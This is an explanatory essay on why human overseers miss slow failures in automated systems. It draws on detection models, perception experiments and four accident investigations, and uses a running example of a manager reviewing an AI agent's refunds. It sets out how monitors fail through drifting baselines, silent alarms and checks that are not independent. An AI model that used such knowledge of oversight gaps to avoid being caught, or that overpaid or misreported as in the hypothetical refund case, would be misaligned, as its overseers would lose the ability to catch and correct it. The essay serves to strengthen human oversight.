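Moray and Inagaki are right that complacency can only be judged against an ideal rate of checking. That rate depends on how much effort a check takes, how often failures occur, and how much harm a late check allows. In the gauge experiments, a fault disappeared if nobody caught it within ten seconds. A slow failure stays and grows, so a person who rarely checks will probably still find it, but late.

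Suppose the shop's manager can review the agent's refunds every week or every four weeks. The table shows how much harm each of three failures does if it begins just after one review and the manager discovers it at the next.

| Failure | Harm with weekly reviews | Harm with four-weekly reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One mistaken refund of £280 | £280 | £280 |
| Overpayments of £40 every day | £280 | £1,120 |
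| Overpayments of £10 on the first day, £20 on the second, and so on | £280 | £4,060 |

The three failures do equal harm when reviews are weekly. If reviews happen every four weeks instead, the mistaken refund does no more harm, the steady overpayments do four times as much, and the growing overpayments do more than fourteen times as much.

Suppose each review takes £50 of the manager's time. Reviewing every four weeks instead of every week then saves £1,950 a year. If the agent makes one large mistaken refund a year, the manager should review every four weeks, because an earlier review would not have prevented the loss. The same is true if the agent has one episode of steady overpayments a year, since the longer wait adds only £840 of harm. But if the overpayments grow during the episode, the longer wait adds £3,780 of harm, so weekly reviews are worth the money.

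The manager in this example can still reasonably check a more reliable agent less often, but the agent has to be much more reliable to justify this when its failures grow than when they stay steady. If growing overpayments began only once every two years, reviewing every four weeks instead of weekly would add an average of £1,890 of harm a year, slightly less than it saves, so it would be just about justified. Weekly reviews are worth their cost if growing overpayments begin little more than once every two years, whereas steady overpayments would have to begin more than about 2.3 times a year.

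The manager is unlikely to learn this from experience. Most of the errors found in reviews will be isolated, and checking every four weeks is good enough for those. Year after year, the manager will find the occasional mistaken refund, lose nothing by finding it late, and conclude that the reviews are frequent enough. That is sensible given the failures they have seen, but the reviews will be too infrequent for a cumulative failure, which they have not seen. Calling this complacency would be unfair if the shop had never told the manager what kind of failure to look for or how often to check.

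The example is also optimistic in assuming that the manager recognises the problem at the first review after it begins. If the growing overpayments start two days before a weekly review, the manager has to spot overpayments of £10 on one day and £20 on the next among a week of ordinary refunds.

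## Why is a gradual decline harder to notice than a sudden break?

A manager who checks a shop's refunds every morning would notice if the average refund doubled overnight, but could miss a rise of a few pence a day. Each day's change is too small to see, though a person could still detect the rise by adding the changes up. Experiments from the 1970s show that people can do this quite well over short periods. But they need a fixed idea of what normal looks like, and in everyday work that idea tends to shift.

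### Adding up small surprises

Eliezer Gai, a doctoral student at MIT, and his supervisor, Renwick Curry, developed a model of how people detect a failure in a reading that always fluctuates. *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (Gai, 1975) describes the model in detail.

The observer predicts the next reading from recent readings and their knowledge of how the system normally behaves, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the residual, and it measures how surprising the reading is. While the system works normally, positive and negative residuals cancel out. After a failure, their average shifts above or below zero.

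The observer keeps a running total of the residuals, but subtracts a small allowance each time so that chance fluctuations don't build up. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. When it passes a limit, they report a failure. If the residuals are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k), with a report when Sₜ > h

where S is the running total, e is the latest residual, k is the allowance and h is the limit. Gai set k at half the size of the shift the observer is looking for. The limit depends on how many misses and false alarms the observer will accept, so it plays the part of the response criterion. A second total, kept in the same way, looks for departures in the opposite direction. Statisticians will recognise the rule as a cumulative sum chart.

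Without the reset, a long normal spell would push the total far below zero, and after a failure began, the total would have to climb all the way back before it came near the limit. An overseer who dismisses a bad week because the system has worked for a year makes nearly the same mistake, since a good year is weak evidence about whether something changed last Monday.

Gai first tried a simpler model, in which people report a failure when a single residual is large enough. But the residual was not unusual when people pressed the button. The running total of the residuals explained their timing much better.

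### Sudden shifts and slow slides

To test the model, Gai had two graduate students watch a horizontal bar that moved randomly up and down around a fixed line on a screen. About four seconds into each trial, the bar's average position began to change. The student pressed one button if the average had moved up and another if it had moved down. In one session, the average shifted to a new position within a second and stayed there. In another, it moved away from the line at a steady speed until the student answered.

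The table gives each student's average detection time. Distances are in standard deviations of the bar's normal movement, and those in the last column are calculated from the average times.

| Change in average position | Student 1 | Student 2 | Distance from normal when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift of 0.5 | 20.9 s | 17.0 s | 0.5 |
| Sudden shift of 1 | 11.5 s | 7.5 s | 1 |
| Sudden shift of 2 | 5.2 s | 4.2 s | 2 |
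| Sudden shift of 3 | 4.2 s | 3.1 s | 3 |
| Slide of 1/12 per second | 12.3 s | 13.2 s | 1.0–1.1 |
| Slide of 1/6 per second | 9.2 s | 9.9 s | 1.5–1.6 |
| Slide of 1/3 per second | 6.8 s | 7.1 s | 2.3–2.4 |
| Slide of 1/2 per second | 5.3 s | 5.7 s | 2.7–2.9 |

Halving a sudden shift roughly doubled the detection time, except among the largest shifts. This is expected under the model, because residuals half as large take twice as long to add up to the same limit. For a slide at speed b, the departure after t seconds is bt, and the accumulated departure is bt²/2. A slide six times slower should therefore take about √6, or 2.4, times as long to detect, and both students took 2.3 times as long.

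The students took longer to detect slower slides, but the bar had moved less by the time they did. If harm is proportional to the departure and adds up over time, the harm at detection was similar at every speed. Both students also detected the slowest slide sooner than the smallest sudden shift, because the slide kept growing while the shift stayed small. Gradual change was not especially hard to detect for people who kept adding up departures from a fixed line.

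The task made failures unusually easy to notice. The students knew that every trial contained one, they had nothing else to do, the screen showed them where the bar belonged, and each trial lasted seconds rather than weeks. The sample was also very small, with only two students from the same laboratory.

Another session showed how much detection time depends on willingness to report. Each trial ended after ten seconds, and the first student's average detection time for the smallest sudden shift fell from 20.9 seconds to 4.4. The deadline forced part of this improvement, because the students had to answer within about six seconds of the failure. Gai also had to assume that the students became more willing to report as time ran out, accepting more false alarms. Most standby overseers have no such deadline pushing them to report doubtful cases.

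Gai and Curry (1977), in *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing*, applied the model to people monitoring several instruments at once. They treated divided attention as extra noise in the readings, so the evidence takes longer to stand out.

Other pilots in flight simulators took much longer to respond to some slow failures than to sudden ones. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), another review for MITRE, describes a study of 24 pilots by Beringer and Harris. When the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft, pilots responded in 1.1 to 4.9 seconds. When the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, drifted slowly, they took 12.7 to 263 seconds. With a range that wide, an organisation that planned around the average pilot would badly underestimate how long the slowest one might take.

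A slow drift is still easier to notice than a failure that produces no movement. In an older simulator study that Gawron also describes, pilots missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot drifted by a quarter of a degree per second, and 39 of 216 in which it stopped controlling the aircraft.

### Steering by hand or watching an autopilot

Someone who steers a system can feel it change as well as see it. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tested whether this helps people detect failures. Five students in flight training followed a moving target with a cursor. In some trials they steered the cursor with a joystick, and in others they watched a simulated autopilot that steered about as accurately as they did. Several times in each trial, the cursor's response suddenly changed, so that it built up speed gradually instead of moving almost at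 once. The students had six seconds to report each change.

The students reported failures considerably faster when steering by hand than when watching. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate when steering, on a measure that takes false alarms into account, but the raw hit rates differ more than this suggests. With no other task to do, the students caught an average of 48% of failures when steering and 69% when watching.

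Wickens and Kessel thought the students who were steering detected failures faster because they got a clue from their own hand movements. Within a second or two of a failure, these students were moving the joystick more quickly to compensate. But a later experiment by the same researchers, which Gawron describes, did not support this explanation. People detected failures just as well with a joystick that had no resistance, which should have given their hands less information.

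All these failures were sudden, so they are a poor guide to slow ones. Ephrath had found the opposite in simulated landings where the aircraft gradually moved off course. People watching an autopilot missed fewer of these failures than people steering by hand, and noticed them sooner. Gawron reports the same pattern in a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, in which 15 professional pilots missed failures only when they were steering the affected axis by hand. Wickens and Kessel suggest that a gradual displacement doesn't require a new way of steering, so steering by hand gave the pilots no sign of it. Steering a simulated aircraft also takes a lot of attention, which may have left less for noticing failures. Either way, returning manual control to people would not necessarily help them detect a slow failure.

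Steering can even hide a failure, because if someone adjusts smoothly to the changed controls, the cursor stays on target and the display looks normal again. Wickens and Kessel cite McDonnell's earlier observation that people sometimes adapted to a change without detecting it. Wickens and Kessel argued that something similar can happen to a person who only watches. Evidence of a failure accumulates at first, but after a while the person's idea of normal begins to include the failed system, and each new reading becomes less surprising. If so, people who don't notice a failure fairly soon become less likely to notice it at all.

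### When the idea of normal moves too

A simple calculation shows how much drift a moving baseline can hide. Suppose a shop's average refund is normally £30, and the daily average varies with a standard deviation of £2. The AI agent that pays the refunds then starts overpaying, which raises the average by 20p a day. The manager has no written baseline, only a sense of what is normal, and each day that sense moves a fifth of the way towards the day's average.

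On the first day, the average refund is 20p above normal. The manager's idea of normal then rises by 4p, so the next day's gap is 36p instead of 40p. As the gap grows, the manager's idea of normal rises by more each day, until it is rising almost as fast as the average refund, at nearly 20p a day, and the gap hardly changes.

More generally, let b be the daily rise, a the fraction by which the baseline moves towards each new reading, and gₜ the gap that the manager sees on day t. The next day's gap is whatever remains of the old one plus the new rise:

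gₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)gₜ + b

The gap stops changing when g = (1 − a)g + b, which gives g = b/a. In the shop, b is 0.1 standard deviations and a is 0.2, so the gap settles at 0.5 standard deviations, or £1.

| Day | True rise in the average refund | Rise the manager sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £1.00 | £0.67 |
| 10 | £2.00 | £0.89 |
| 20 | £4.00 | £0.99 |
| 50 | £10.00 | £1.00 |
| 100 | £20.00 | £1.00 |

By day 100 the average refund is £50 instead of £30, but the manager sees an excess of only £1, well within ordinary daily variation. If the average had jumped by £20 in a single day, the manager would have seen the whole £20. If nobody acted on it, even that gap would shrink to £16 the next day and to less than £3 by the tenth day.

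Adding up the gaps, as Gai's observers did, catches a steady gap but can miss a slow drift. Suppose the manager subtracts an allowance from each day's gap, using Gai's setting of one-eighth of a standard deviation, which is 25p here. A steady gap of £1 then adds 75p a day to the total, which will eventually pass any limit. But if refunds rise by only 4p a day, the gap settles at 20p, which is less than the allowance. The total then builds up only by chance, although after 500 days the average refund is again £20 too high. Against a fixed baseline of £30, the excess would exceed the allowance within a week. In general, this kind of observer can miss drift as long as the settled gap, b/a, is smaller than the allowance, k.

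Gai's students did not have this problem because they knew the bar belonged at the line. In the model, their predictions adjust to part of any shift, but the rest stays visible and grows as the bar moves away from the line.

The fraction of a fifth is invented, and a manager who adjusted more slowly would be more likely to notice the problem. If their idea of normal moved by only a fiftieth each day, the visible gap would eventually reach £10. But they would also take much longer to accept a legitimate change, such as a rise in the shop's prices, and would keep investigating correct refunds. People have good reason to update their idea of normal, but the daily figures may not show whether a change is legitimate.

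### Changes in full view

Experiments on vision suggest that people can miss gradual change even while looking for it. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds. In one experiment, an object faded in or out, and in the other, part of the scene changed colour. People then clicked where they thought the change had occurred.

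When the researchers switched instantly from the first picture to the last, people noticed 97% of the object changes and 92% of the colour changes. When the same changes happened gradually, other groups noticed only 64% of the object changes and 31% of the colour changes. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because people who saw only one picture and guessed what might change were right 16% to 20% of the time.

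A gradual change lacks the flicker that draws the eye to an instant one. This problem differs from a moving baseline, because people may never have looked at the part that was changing. Bigger changes were no easier to find. The researchers also showed a blank screen for a quarter of a second between the two pictures, which hides the flicker of an instant change. People then found 57% of object changes and 41% of colour changes, so watching the whole change gave them little or no advantage over seeing only the beginning and the end.

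In a pilot study, one participant discovered without help that they could study the picture at the start, close their eyes, and open them at the end to compare the two. A manager could similarly compare this week's refunds with a saved record from three months ago instead of relying on a feeling that something has changed.

Other experiments come closer to the idea of a moving baseline. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier finding that people overlook a gradual rotation of a scene but notice when it jumps back to the original view, which by then looks unusual. In the paper's own experiments, a large area of a scene changed colour over 16 seconds. People who missed the change seemed to have a precise but fragile memory of recent colours and a longer-lasting memory too vague to tell the earlier colours from the later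 ones, so comparing the two memories would not have revealed the change.

In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed people a cartoon couch that slowly changed colour for up to 40 seconds, then asked them what colour it was. People tended to choose a colour the couch had been earlier, even though the couch was still on the screen when the question appeared. In one experiment, only 43 of 198 people said they had noticed a change. When the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same colour, people's answers were much more accurate. The researchers conclude that the visual system blends what a person has just seen into what they see now, as long as both seem to be the same object.

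Frey and Whitney's results do not exactly fit the arithmetic of the refunds example. The error kept growing as the colour moved further from where it began. If perception were a running average that moved a fixed fraction of the way to each new colour, the error would grow at first and then level off. Forty seconds may have been too short for it to level off, or the real process may be more complicated. In both cases the change looks smaller than it is, in the refunds example because the manager's standard moves towards the current figures, and in this experiment because people's view of the current colour stayed close to the old one.

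A manager's judgement of refunds over three months may not work like someone's perception of a couch over 40 seconds. The manager also has records, but these help only if someone compares the latest figures with old ones, and last week's figures are the most likely to be at hand.

### A silent loss of reliability

Many overseers have to judge whether a system is making more mistakes than it used to. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined how large a decline people need to see before they report one. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In a training phase, they learned the aid's reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. Then, over another 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, without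 any warning. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they decided it had become less reliable. Each person did this in 12 scenarios.

From these reports, Tan and colleagues estimated the drop in reliability that would give a 50% chance of a report within a given number of trials.

| Trials completed | Drop needed, starting from 75% | Drop needed, starting from 90% |
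|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 trials are rough, because they lie well beyond the largest drop anyone in the experiment saw. The difference between the two starting levels was statistically clear only at 80 and 100 trials, when people needed a larger drop before they reported a failure in the aid that had started out more reliable.

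People reached the 50% mark sooner with the less reliable aid partly because they were already more inclined to report a failure, though a good record could also make people worse at noticing a decline. The intercepts of Tan and colleagues' fitted curves give the chance of a report when reliability has not dropped. After 100 trials, the intercept is −0.788 for the 75% aid and −2.359 for the 90% aid. An intercept of x corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a typical participant had a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a failure with the 75% aid, but only 9% with the 90% aid.

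The same curves give a 68% chance of reporting a 5-point drop from 75%, and a 55% chance from 90%. If we treat these as hit rates and the false reports as false-alarm rates, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.0 for the 75% aid and 1.5 for the 90% aid, and the criterion (c) is about 0 and 0.6. On this calculation, people were better at distinguishing a 5-point drop from no drop when the aid started at 90%, but they needed more evidence before reporting it. Tan and colleagues likewise suggest that high initial reliability makes people's criterion more conservative.

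The difference in sensitivity makes sense, because five extra mistakes stand out more against ten than against twenty-five. People also needed such large drops early on because they had seen so few mistakes. In 20 trials, an aid that is 90% reliable makes about two mistakes, and one that has fallen to 85% makes about three. Nobody could reliably tell these apart. After 100 trials the expected numbers are 10 and 15, but either could easily be three or four higher or lower by chance. Some of the delay in detecting a small decline therefore comes from the limited evidence, and a more attentive overseer could not remove it.

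Standby overseers would probably do worse than these participants, who checked every answer, knew to look for a decline, and had just spent at least 60 trials learning what was normal. An organisation could also use the method to test its own overseers under more realistic conditions.

The drops in this experiment were silent but sudden. If reliability had fallen evenly from 90% to 85% over the 100 trials, the aid would have made only two or three extra mistakes on average, most of them in the later trials, compared with five if it had been at 85% from the start. Participants would have had half as much evidence. If the decline had begun while they were still learning how reliable the aid was, they would have included some of those mistakes in their baseline.

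## How did slow failures get past human monitors at sea, in the air and in industry?

People in experiments usually know they are being tested, and they rarely have to keep watch for more than a few hours. Accident investigators study people who were at work, and often have logs and recorders from which they can work out when a system began to go wrong and how long its monitors took to notice.

The four accidents described here involved a ship, an aircraft, a power grid and a fuel tank. In each, people were responsible for an automated system and had time to step in before the damage was done. They missed the failure for different reasons.

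### A position checked against itself

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. The ship ran aground, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a loose cable.

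At 12:52, less than an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna separated. Except for a brief recovery about 17 minutes later, the receiver had no satellite signal for the rest of the voyage. It switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known one using only speed and heading. The estimate left out the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The autopilot relied on the receiver, so it didn't correct for them either. Over the next 33 and a half hours the ship drifted 17 nautical miles off its track, which is about half a nautical mile an hour, or roughly a degree and a half away from its intended course.

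The receiver warned of the problem with a one-second chirp, then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters for as long as the problem lasted. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant and went to the receiver every hour for a position, but none of them noticed the letters during the voyage.

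They relied instead on a louder alarm in the autopilot, which made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if that estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations drew on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly even though both were wrong.

The alarm was poorly suited to slow drift in any case. Whenever the two positions were close enough, the autopilot restarted its own estimate from the receiver's position, so the alarm's baseline moved with the receiver's error. At half a mile an hour, an error takes about 13 minutes to reach 200 metres. If the autopilot restarted its estimate more often than that, the gap between the two positions would never have reached 200 metres.

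The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, apparently to check the automated system. But they took the positions from the same GPS receiver that the map on the radar screen used, so the chart and the map were bound to agree.

The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which finds its position from radio stations on land. The officers expected the Loran-C and GPS positions to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and to within about 500 metres near the US coast. At the average rate of drift, the gap would have passed two miles after about four hours. The navigator had compared the two just after departure, before the cable separated. The NTSB concluded that nobody deliberately cross-checked them on the voyage, perhaps because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. This looks like automation complacency, but no company procedure required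 the comparison.

On the second evening, the officers began to get evidence from outside the ship. The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar echo appeared at about the right time and place. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing which buoy it was, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

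The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never found the next buoy. He told the master that he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy. Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The master had the GPS compared with the Loran-C only after the grounding, and learned that the GPS position was at least 15 miles off. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

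The officers had checked the ship's position dozens of times, but never against an independent source. A shop manager would make the same mistake by comparing an AI agent's weekly summary of refunds with a log that the agent also wrote. The shop's bank statement would be a better check, because the agent doesn't produce it.

### An autopilot running out of control

Sometimes monitors know that something has failed but don't see how much the automation is compensating for it. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles, with 274 people on board. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

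At about 10:11, the outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three. A minute and a half later it went out. The greater thrust on the left now turned and rolled the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot could not move the rudder. Instead, it held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, and it could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees.

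| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 23° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The crew noticed the engine trouble almost at once, and the flight engineer tried to restart the engine. The captain watched the airspeed, which fell from about 251 knots to 221. For almost three minutes the instrument that shows bank looked nearly normal, and the heading changed by only about four degrees. Apart from the airspeed, only the control wheel showed the situation getting worse. The captain was not holding it and did not regularly look at it.

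The procedure in his training manual for this situation was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot. The captain did not use the rudder. He disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50, but only to lower the nose faster and regain speed. By then the aircraft was banked at 64 degrees. It rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the captain regained control only when it came out of the clouds. Two people were seriously injured.

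The captain found out about the bank 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine first faltered, and 67 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit. The failure was faster than that of a ship drifting for a day and a half, but it developed in a similar way. The autopilot made a series of small corrections, and each one worked but left it with less control in reserve. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

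A monitor needed to watch the inlet valve in Bainbridge's example of the leaking tank, and the autopilot's remaining control authority on Flight 006. That authority fell from 16 degrees to 3 in the 40 seconds before 10:13:10, which would have given anyone watching it a clear warning 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot.

### Alarms that stopped without notice

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost electricity. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout began in northern Ohio, on lines run by the utility FirstEnergy.

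FirstEnergy's computer trouble began at 14:14, when the control room's alarm and logging function stopped working, according to btw.media's account of the investigation. The failure did no harm for the next 50 minutes because the grid was still within its operating limits. Then, at 15:05:41, one of the company's 345-kilovolt transmission lines touched a tree and went out of service.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force lists the loss of three major power lines between 15:05 and 15:57. Each loss shifted power onto the remaining lines, which left them more heavily loaded. The smaller 138-kilovolt lines began to fail too at 15:39. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, switched off, and the failures spread across the region within minutes.

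Alarms should have alerted the operators to each lost line, but they had stopped working. A broken alarm can look the same to an operator as a working one when all is well, because both are silent. Silence is evidence that the lines are sound only if the alarm works. Operators who treat silence as a sign of safety are assuming that it does, and they may have no recent evidence for that.

FirstEnergy's staff had other evidence that the grid was under strain. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, one operator was worried about low voltages by 13:13 and asked for more support from power stations. But the dispatchers consistently said that the voltages, though low, were in line with past ones. They may have been right, but if a grid has often run at low voltage, past readings show what is usual, not how much strain the grid can take.

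The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports the task force's finding that FirstEnergy did not recognise or understand its system's deteriorating condition. The utility could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its network around Cleveland. This would have been a hard decision even for someone who saw the danger, because it meant cutting off customers to avoid a collapse that had not happened yet.

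FirstEnergy lost the Sammis-Star line 1 hour and 52 minutes after its alarms failed and an hour after the first line loss. It did not understand the state of its grid in time to act.

NERC is the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, and its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) argues that the causes were the decisions and failures to act of people and organisations, not events such as "the alarm processor failed". The report is right that a failed alarm doesn't push a power line into a tree, and that someone was responsible for trimming the tree. But the lack of alarms still helps to explain why the operators made so little use of the hour that followed.

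### A gauge that froze and a switch that could not work

Safety engineers often add a backstop, a separate device that acts if both the main system and the people watching it fail. The Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, had one on Tank 912. *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority (the two UK regulators that jointly oversee such sites), explains why it didn't work.

A delivery of petrol into the tank began at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning, the level on the control-room display stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing in. The gauge had three alarms at successively higher levels, but all three depended on its reading, which was now stuck below them. Control-room staff normally waited for an alarm before acting. As in Ohio, the absence of alarms seemed to mean that all was well, so the supervisor took no action.

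Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the flow as 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, entered between the gauge sticking and 05:37, by which time the tank was overflowing. The display showed no change during that period.

A level reading that stays flat while a tank is filling must be wrong, and the gauging system could have detected this. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, staff could enter a tank's planned movement and receive an alarm if the level did not change accordingly. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and the operators had not been using the function as intended. They also had little control over when fuel arrived from two of the site's three pipelines, or how fast, which made it harder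 to work out what the level should be.

The backup was a high-level switch that did not depend on the gauge. If petrol reached it, it was supposed to sound an alarm and close the valves automatically. A padlock was supposed to hold the switch's test lever in its working position, but the contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they installed the switch without it. After each periodic test, the lever was either left in a position that disabled the switch or free to fall into one.

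The contractor had installed the switch in July 2004, so the depot may have had no working backstop for up to 17 months. In normal operation, petrol never reaches a high-level switch, so a broken one looks the same as a good one. Staff who know that a backstop exists may also worry less about the equipment it backs up.

The gauge had stuck from time to time since a service in August, and *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) counts 14 tank gauging faults in three months. The Competent Authority found that the response was a series of temporary fixes. The depot therefore had a second, slower failure, in which people got used to a gauge they could not trust.

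People outside the control room discovered the overflow. Petrol spilling from the roof vents formed a white cloud that spread to about 360 metres across, and tanker drivers and passers-by alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm button at 06:01, 2 hours and 56 minutes after the gauge stuck. The button also started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Regulators later secured convictions against five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

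### What accident reports leave out

Investigation reports are mostly about failures that people missed, because a failure that someone catches may get only a line in a logbook. The engine on Flight 006 had also lost thrust on 15 and 18 February, at 41,000 and 43,000 feet. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and flew on safely. The public knows about those two incidents only because the third became an accident. Officers on other ships may also have noticed the letters "DR" and had a cable reconnected, but nobody would have investigated.

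For this reason, the four accidents can't show how often standby overseers miss slow failures, or which mechanism is the most common. They were also chosen to illustrate four different mechanisms, and other accidents might have suggested different ones. They do show that each mechanism can lead qualified people to miss a slow failure, even when they have working instruments and time to act.

Warning signs also look clearer to someone who knows the outcome. For more than 33 hours, a printer on the back wall of the Royal Majesty's bridge recorded the course alternately as 197° and 000°, while the ship was steering about 336°. The discrepancy is obvious to an investigator, but the officers had no particular reason to read the printout. The letters on the GPS receiver had also appeared many times before, during brief losses of signal. We can't judge how strong a warning was without knowing how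 often people saw the same sign when nothing was seriously wrong, and accident reports seldom include that information.

About an hour and three quarters before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The NTSB investigators thought it reasonable that he did not respond, because the call did not sound urgent, was mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and seemed to concern a ship somewhere else. They were more critical of the response to the red lights and the missing buoy.

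Some of the evidence also depends on people's memories. The voice recorder on Flight 006 kept only the last 30 minutes of sound and ran until after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. The crew remembered their attitude instruments failing and the other three engines losing power. The investigators concluded that the instruments had worked, the engines had kept running and the pilots had become disoriented.

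The chief officer of the Royal Majesty testified that he compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00, and that the Loran-C position was about a mile southeast of the GPS position. At the average rate of drift, the ship was by then about 14 miles west-southwest of its GPS position. If the Loran-C was working, as it was when the ship grounded, his account can't be right.

Even when investigators agree on the events, they can disagree about what mattered most. The NTSB blamed the Flight 006 accident on the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The University of Bielefeld's *A 1985 B747 Incident* considers the main mistake to be flying too high for the aircraft to stay level after losing an engine. The NTSB's figures give this some support, since they put the aircraft's long-range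 cruising altitude on three engines at 37,000 feet. If so, a more watchful captain would still have had to descend promptly, but he would probably have done so under control.

### Comparing the four accidents

Most of these accidents involved more than one mechanism. The Royal Majesty, too, had a backstop that could not work, because its shallow-water alarm was set to zero metres, as it usually was in harbour, instead of the three metres the officers used at sea. At three metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The officers also took silence to mean that all was well, because in the past the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded when the GPS signal failed. At Buncefield, the supervisor waited for alarms, and nobody compared the frozen gauge with the flow of petrol.

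However, these failures needed different remedies. A second source of information would have exposed the ship's drift. It would not have helped Flight 006 much, because the captain's instruments were accurate but his routine checks left out the important one. The operators in Ohio needed a way to tell whether a lack of alarms meant that the grid was stable or that the alarm system had failed. The staff at Buncefield needed a test that left the switch in working order.

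These accidents also differ from a case like the overpaid refunds, in which the shop loses money from the first day. The Royal Majesty could drift for a day without damage, and the tank at Buncefield could fill safely until it was full. The danger built up slowly, but most of the harm came at the end. Monitors can notice such a failure late without harm, as long as they still have time to act. But they have no early losses to alert them, so the damage may be the first thing they notice.

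In the table, detection delay runs from the onset that investigators later identified.

| | Royal Majesty | Flight 006 | 2003 blackout | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 12:52, GPS cable comes apart | 10:11, engine falters | 14:14, alarms stop; 15:05, first line lost | 03:05, gauge sticks |
| Rate of drift | Half a nautical mile an hour | Wheel goes from 7° to its limit in 73 seconds | Three major lines lost in under an hour | 550,000 litres an hour |
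| What monitors could see | Map showing the ship on track; small warning letters | Nearly level wings, falling airspeed, turned wheel | Low voltages, no alarms | Level reading that did not move |
| What should have prompted action | Position and depth alarms | Engine-failure procedure | Alarms for lost lines | Gauge alarms and high-level switch |
| What revealed the failure | The grounding | Steep bank as the captain disconnected the autopilot | The spreading collapse | Cloud of petrol vapour |
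| Detection delay | 33½ hours | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Not recognised in time; 1 hour 52 minutes from alarm failure to collapse | 2 hours 56 minutes |
| Main mechanism | No independent cross-check | Automation that hid its own effort | Silence read as safety | Backstop that had failed unnoticed |

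## Do people who supervise AI agents show the same lapses?

The officers of the Royal Majesty plotted their position every hour, but always from the same faulty receiver. Similarly, recent studies have found that most people working with AI agents check the agent's work, but often in ways that could not reveal a fault.

### Code that looked fine

For their 2026 paper *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without much thought. Some had done so on purpose, because little was at stake. Others noticed only when something went visibly wrong. One person started checking properly again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

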